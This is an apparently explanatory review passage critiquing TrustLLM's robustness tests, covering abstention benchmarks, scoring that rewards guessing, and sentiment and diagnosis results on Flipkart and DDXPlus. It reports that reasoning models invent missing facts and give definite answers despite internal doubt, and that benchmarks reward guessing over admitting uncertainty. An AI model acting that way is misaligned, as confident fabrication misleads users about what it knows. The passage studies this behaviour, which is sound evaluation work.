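According to *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (2025), MetaTool has 4,287 test cases involving 199 tools, and one of its four parts tests whether a model will say that none of the available tools is suitable. The model can therefore be wrong by choosing an unsuitable tool or overlooking a suitable one.

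*Adaptive Tool Use in Large Language Models with Meta-Cognition Trigger* (2025) introduced another benchmark, MeCa, in which people reviewed every query. Some of its tasks need no tool, some need a tool that is available, and some need one that is missing. This design fits current assistants better than TrustLLM's test because whether a request is impossible depends on what the assistant has been given.

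### AbstentionBench

Later research usually calls declining to give a definite answer "abstention". Besides refusals, *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) includes replies that express uncertainty, point out a false assumption or answer only part of a question. One of its examples is a question about how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram. The dose depends on the dog's weight, which the user has not mentioned, so a good reply would ask for it.

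The researchers, from Meta, reviewed 82 existing datasets and built a benchmark from 20 datasets, three of them newly adapted from mathematics and science tests. It has more than 35,000 unanswerable questions of six kinds:

- questions to which nobody knows the answer
- questions based on a false premise
- questions about events after the model's training
- questions whose answer depends on personal views
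- questions that leave out necessary facts
- questions whose intent is unclear

The questions about later events are closest to TrustLLM's requests for current information.

AbstentionBench's main score is recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained, which is much like TrustLLM's RtA. Because AbstentionBench also contains answerable questions, it can measure precision, the share of a model's abstentions that were appropriate. A model that always abstained would have perfect recall but poor precision. The models generally had high precision, so Kirichenko and colleagues concentrate on recall.

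A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, judged whether each reply was an abstention. It agreed with human labels on 88% of a sample, so small differences between models mean little.

The 20 models included GPT-4o, OpenAI's o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all of which newer models have since replaced. GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 32B did best on average, but no model led on every dataset. Results ranged from almost perfect on a set of questions with unknown answers to almost zero on MediQ, a medical dataset. Size made hardly any difference among Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, similar to TrustLLM's results for Llama2.

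### Reasoning and abstention

Reasoning models are trained to work through a problem in writing before they answer. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were made from, and found that this training made the models worse at noticing missing information, with abstention 24% lower on average. Abstention fell even in mathematics and science, the subjects the training had focused on. Letting the models reason for longer improved their accuracy on answerable problems but generally made abstention worse.

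The researchers created some of the mathematics questions by deleting everything before the final question in ordinary word problems. A model might then have to work out how much money someone has left without being given the starting amount. The reasoning models often made up the missing facts. Their written reasoning sometimes included doubts, but their final answer was still definite.

*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports a similar gap. It finds that reasoning models have some internal sense of whether a problem can be solved, but often fail to tell the user when it can't. A score based only on the final reply does not separate this failure from failing to recognize that the problem is unsolvable.

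In AbstentionBench, models abstained more often with a carefully written system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that such a prompt fixes models' underlying difficulty with reasoning about uncertainty. The result still shows that a model's refusal rate depends partly on its instructions. TrustLLM used plain prompts, so its scores could differ under other instructions.

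### Why models guess

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that ordinary training and testing encourage models to guess. They begin with the first stage of training, in which a model learns to imitate a large body of text. They prove that, apart from some correction terms, the model's rate of false statements is at least twice its error rate on the easier task of judging whether a given statement is valid.

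A model can do little better than guess at facts that follow no pattern, such as strangers' birthdays, unless it has seen the answer. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, the theory predicts that the model will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after this first stage. The same reasoning seems to apply to many of TrustLLM's requests, since no training text can contain a tweet that hasn't been written yet.

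Later training could teach a model to say when it doesn't know, but Kalai and colleagues argue that most benchmarks discourage this. These benchmarks typically give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model guessing a birthday has about a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so guessing earns about 1/365 of a point on average. A model that always guesses will therefore outscore an otherwise identical one that admits uncertainty.

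Even partial credit for saying "I don't know" may not be enough to discourage made-up answers. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) discusses WildBench, which grades replies to real user requests on a ten-point scale. The WildBench grading guide suggests that "I don't know" should score lower than a fair answer with minor made-up details.

Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks to change their scoring, rather than leave the problem to a few specialized tests. If models lost one point for a wrong answer, for example, guessing would raise a model's expected score only when it had a better than even chance of being right. The birthday guess would then lose almost a full point on average.

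TrustLLM's test rewards every refusal and never penalizes an unnecessary one, which is the opposite bias from the benchmarks the paper criticizes. Penalizing wrong answers would not fix this by itself, since a model that always declined would still get a perfect score on a set of impossible requests. The test would also need questions the model can answer, with points for correct answers.

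## Accuracy on data assumed to be new to the models

TrustLLM's fourth robustness test used tasks the models could do, but with data that Sun and colleagues assumed none of the models had seen. They call this out-of-distribution (OOD) generalization. The data were customer reviews from Flipkart, an Indian online shop, and computer-generated patients from DDXPlus, a medical dataset.

### The reviews and the patients

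The Flipkart dataset has 205,053 reviews of 104 types of product, such as electronics and clothing. Sun and colleagues drew 400 reviews at random and asked each model to classify them as positive, neutral or negative. The prompt included the customer's star rating as well as the review's title and text.

According to Baselight's copy of the original description, *Flipkart Product Reviews With Sentiment Dataset*, the dataset's creators labelled the reviews with VADER, a program that rates the emotional tone of text, and then checked the labels by hand.

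*DDXPlus* (2022) introduced synthetic records of about 1.3 million patients, each with an age, sex, symptoms, medical history and correct diagnosis. For 100 of these patients, Sun and colleagues gave the models the patient's details and a simulated conversation with a doctor, then asked for one diagnosis from a list. TrustLLM describes 50 possible diagnoses, while *H-DDx* (2025), a study of medical diagnosis, counts 49. Either way, a random guess would be right about 2% of the time.

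DDXPlus also records how severe each condition is. TrustLLM's scoring does not use this information, so missing a dangerous illness lowers a model's score no more than missing a mild one.

### How micro F1 works

Micro F1 is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP is the number of correct labels the model gave (true positives), FP is the number of wrong labels it gave (false positives), and FN is the number of correct labels it failed to give (false negatives). If a model gives every item exactly one label, each mistake adds one false positive and one false negative, so the score equals accuracy.

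Accuracy and micro F1 differ when a model leaves some items unanswered. Suppose a model diagnoses 90 of 100 patients and gets 85 right. Its accuracy is 0.85. It has 85 true positives, 5 false positives and 15 false negatives, so its micro F1 is 170/190, or 0.895.

If every model had given one answer for each of the 100 DDXPlus patients, all 16 scores would be whole hundredths, but 13 are not. Some answers were probably missing or discarded, and TrustLLM does not report how many.

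The researchers identified answers by searching for keywords. For the diagnoses, they also searched for phrases such as "most likely diagnosis", and people read the replies that the software could not match. The diagnosis scores therefore depend less on exact wording than the AdvGLUE scores do.

### Results

The overall score is the plain average of the two tasks, so one patient counts as much as four reviews.

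| Model | Reviews | Diagnosis | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.952 | 0.895 | 0.923 |
| Llama2-13b | 0.966 | 0.802 | 0.884 |
| Oasst-12b | 0.957 | 0.810 | 0.883 |
| Llama2-70b | 0.965 | 0.781 | 0.873 |
| WizardLM-13b | 0.947 | 0.795 | 0.871 |
| ChatGPT | 0.903 | 0.830 | 0.867 |
| Vicuna-13b | 0.904 | 0.773 | 0.839 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.935 | 0.710 | 0.822 |
| Mistral-7b | 0.878 | 0.765 | 0.822 |
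| ERNIE | 0.942 | 0.649 | 0.795 |
| Vicuna-33b | 0.920 | 0.649 | 0.785 |
| ChatGLM2 | 0.945 | 0.611 | 0.778 |
| Llama2-7b | 0.962 | 0.592 | 0.777 |
| Vicuna-7b | 0.740 | 0.765 | 0.753 |
| Koala-13b | 0.864 | 0.305 | 0.584 |
| Baichuan-13b | 0.403 | 0.676 | 0.539 |

GPT-4 came first because of its diagnoses. On reviews it was fifth, narrowly behind Oasst-12b and all three Llama2 models.

The two F1 scores in TrustLLM's headline comparison, "over 92%" and "around 30%", measure different things. The higher figure is GPT-4's average over both tasks, while the lower one is Koala-13b's score on diagnosis alone. The lowest average is Baichuan-13b's 0.539. Scores on diagnosis alone range from 0.305 to 0.895.

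Oddly, Baichuan-13b did much better at choosing among 50 diseases than among three sentiments. It may have phrased its answers about the reviews in ways the keyword search missed, as seems to have happened often on AdvGLUE.

### How hard the review task was

An unofficial copy of the reviews on Hugging Face, *flipkart data*, suggests that the task required little reading. Of the first 100 reviews, 88 are labeled "positive". A program that ignored the text and answered "positive" for three or more stars and "negative" for fewer would match 95 of the 100 labels, which is close to GPT-4's score of 0.952 in TrustLLM.

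Those 100 reviews cover only three air coolers, so the 400 that TrustLLM used may have had a different mix of labels. But a high score is still weak evidence of generalization, because a model might get one from the star rating alone.

Some labels are also wrong. One reviewer gives a cooler one star and tells people not to buy it, yet the label is "positive", so the correct answer, "negative", counts as an error.

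### Earlier and later results on the same datasets

The choice of datasets comes from *On the Robustness of ChatGPT* by Wang, Hu and colleagues (2023), who wanted data released after 2021, the latest year they believed ChatGPT's training data covered. They tested ten models on 331 Flipkart reviews and the records of 100 DDXPlus patients, which they translated from French. Two of the researchers, Jindong Wang and Xing Xie, also worked on TrustLLM.

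ChatGPT had an F1 of 60.6% on the reviews, the same as DeBERTa-L, a much smaller language model with 435 million parameters. It had the highest score on diagnosis, but that was only 20.2%. In TrustLLM, ChatGPT scored 90.3% on the reviews and 83.0% on diagnosis.

OpenAI had updated ChatGPT in the meantime, but the scoring may also have affected the results. Wang, Hu and colleagues found that ChatGPT tended to offer suggestions instead of a definite diagnosis, which makes its answers harder to match to a label. They also do not specify which version of F1 they used.

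The Llama2 models show a similar gap. Yang, Tab and colleagues (2024), in *On Adversarial Robustness and Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Large Language Models*, report diagnosis accuracies of 0.140 for Llama2-7b and 0.210 for Llama2-13b, compared with 0.592 and 0.802 in TrustLLM. They required answers in a fixed computer-readable format and suspect that this distracted the models from the task. When they had another model, Mixtral-8x7b, find and clean up unusual wording before answering, its accuracy rose from 0.37 to 0.60.

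The same model's diagnosis score can differ by around 60 points between studies, about as much as the gap between the best and worst models in TrustLLM. The scores are weak evidence of how often a model would diagnose patients correctly under other conditions.

### Whether smaller models generalized better

Sun and colleagues write that smaller models such as Llama2-13b outperformed larger ones such as Llama2-70b on both datasets. These two models differed by 0.021 on diagnosis, or about two patients, and by 0.001 on reviews, or less than one review.

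The standard error estimates how much such a difference could vary by chance. For two models with scores *p*₁ and *p*₂ on *n* items each, it is roughly √[(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))/*n*]. That gives 0.057 for diagnosis and 0.013 for reviews, both much larger than the observed differences. A 95% confidence interval for the diagnosis gap runs from about −0.09 to 0.13, so either model could be better.

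This formula assumes that the two models were tested on different patients. If they were tested on the same ones, the error could be smaller, but not by enough to matter. Even if the models had disagreed about only two patients and Llama2-13b had been right about both, two equally accurate models would produce a result that one-sided half the time.

Other comparisons within a series favor larger models:

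- Llama2-13b beat Llama2-7b on diagnosis by 0.210, more than three standard errors.
- Vicuna-13b beat Vicuna-7b on reviews by 0.164, about six standard errors.

The best evidence for the opposite pattern is that Vicuna-33b scored about 0.12 lower on diagnosis than both smaller Vicuna models. Each gap is just under two standard errors. With 12 such comparisons across the two series, one or two gaps that large could easily occur by chance.

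These results are consistent with TrustLLM's more cautious claim that models with more parameters do not consistently perform better on out-of-distribution data, but they do not show that smaller models generalize better.

### Overfitting and inverse relations

Sun and colleagues suggest two explanations for Llama2-13b's lead. One is overfitting, in which a model learns its training data so closely that it does worse on other data. The other is that models which do better on familiar data do worse on unfamiliar data. The lead is well within sampling error, so neither explanation is needed.

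Wang, Hu and colleagues had already suggested the same two explanations when Flan-T5-L beat the larger models OPT-66B and BLOOM. Size was not the only likely cause, because Flan-T5-L had been trained to follow instructions, and they credit that training for its good results elsewhere in the study.

Sun and colleagues cite *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Oh and colleagues, 2022) for the inverse relation. This can happen when a pattern that improves accuracy on familiar data lowers it on new data. For example, suppose the training photos show cows on grass and camels on sand, while the new photos show the reverse. A model that relies more on the background will do better on the training photos and worse on the new ones.

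Teney and colleagues found this inverse relation in Camelyon17, a set of medical tissue images. They repeatedly retrained the final layer of image classifiers, each time for one to ten passes through the data. With more training, accuracy on familiar images tended to rise slightly while accuracy on unfamiliar ones fell. They also found inverse relations, to varying degrees, in four of five other datasets.

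Accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on unfamiliar data usually rise together. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found this pattern across many image classifiers, whatever their design or amount of training, though the correlation was weaker in some cases, including Camelyon17. If the relation depends on how the data changes, their results are compatible with those of Teney and colleagues, who expect inverse relations mainly when the change is severe.

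TrustLLM cannot show how its models' accuracy on data assumed to be new relates to their accuracy on familiar data, because it has no matching set of familiar reviews or patients. Sun and colleagues describe their results as generally consistent with a positive relation, since GPT-4 led on the assumed-new data as it did on many conventional tasks.

### Whether the data were really new

Sun and colleagues treated datasets released after 2021 as out-of-distribution because most models had probably not trained on them. They acknowledged that this approach is limited because developers disclose little about their training data.

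The only training cutoff TrustLLM mentions is GPT-4's, in 2021. According to Meta's documentation, Llama2's main training data has a cutoff of September 2022, four months after the DDXPlus paper appeared, and some of its fine-tuning data is as recent as July 2023. The Flipkart dataset's creators collected its reviews in December 2022, but customers could have posted them earlier.

Even if no model had seen these exact items, the tasks were familiar, because the internet is full of product reviews and descriptions of diseases. Wang, Hu and colleagues conceded that their test data might not be out-of-distribution for this reason, and called the datasets "out-of-example" instead. That term also fits TrustLLM's test better, because the test measures performance on probably new examples of familiar kinds of text.

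Sun and colleagues also write that even the largest models still perform far worse than humans, but they give no human score for either dataset. The best model scores 0.966 on reviews, and some of the labels are wrong, so people may have little room to do better on that task.

### Contamination

Contamination means that test items, or close copies of them, were in a model's training data. Zhang and colleagues list it as a general problem in testing the robustness of language models, because the models are trained on so much text.

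Training a model on benchmark data can raise its scores substantially. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), researchers trained one copy of a Qwen model on 15,000 ordinary examples and another on 10,000 ordinary examples plus three repetitions of six whole benchmarks. The contaminated copy averaged 53.27% on those benchmarks, compared with 42.47% for the other.

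However, contamination does not always raise scores. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes two training runs, one with benchmark material removed and one with it left in. Removing it lowered scores substantially on some benchmarks but made almost no difference on others. The drops do not prove memorization, because the removed material included useful practice on the same kinds of task.

DDXPlus has been public for more than four years, so newer models may well have trained on it. *Evolving Interactive Diagnostic Agents in a Virtual Clinical Environment* (2025) reports diagnosis accuracy of 94.57% for Claude-4-sonnet (95% confidence interval 92.35% to 96.38%), 91.55% for GPT-4o and 80.68% for GPT-OSS-120B. Newer models have since replaced these. The test also differed from TrustLLM's, so the figures do not measure progress since GPT-4's 0.895.

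### Benchmarks that keep changing

Researchers now try to avoid contamination by regularly adding new test items. They can then compare a model's scores on items from before and after its training cutoff.

Lichao Sun is the corresponding author of one such benchmark, *LiveMedBench* (Yan, Ji and colleagues, 2026). The team collects new cases every week from online medical communities where verified doctors answer questions, and turns the doctors' advice into a list of specific points for grading each model's reply. At publication it had 2,756 cases, and GPT-5.2 scored highest of 38 models, at 39.2%.

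About 84% of the models scored lower on cases from after their training cutoff. Yan and colleagues see this as evidence of widespread contamination risk. But the drops could also reflect changes in medical knowledge or harder cases. Comparing models with different cutoffs on the same cases would help test whether difficulty explains the drops, because harder cases should lower every model's score, including those of models with later cutoffs.

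Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *LiveClin*, whose questions are based on recently published medical case reports and updated twice a year. GPT-5 scored as high as 45.0% on cases from before its cutoff and nearly 10 percentage points lower on later ones. The researchers attribute such gaps to both contamination and outdated knowledge, but their comparison does not separate the two.

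LiveClin also compares the models with humans, which TrustLLM does not. Chief physicians had the highest accuracy, followed closely by attending physicians, and both groups beat most of the 26 models. The best model answered 35.7% of cases correctly.
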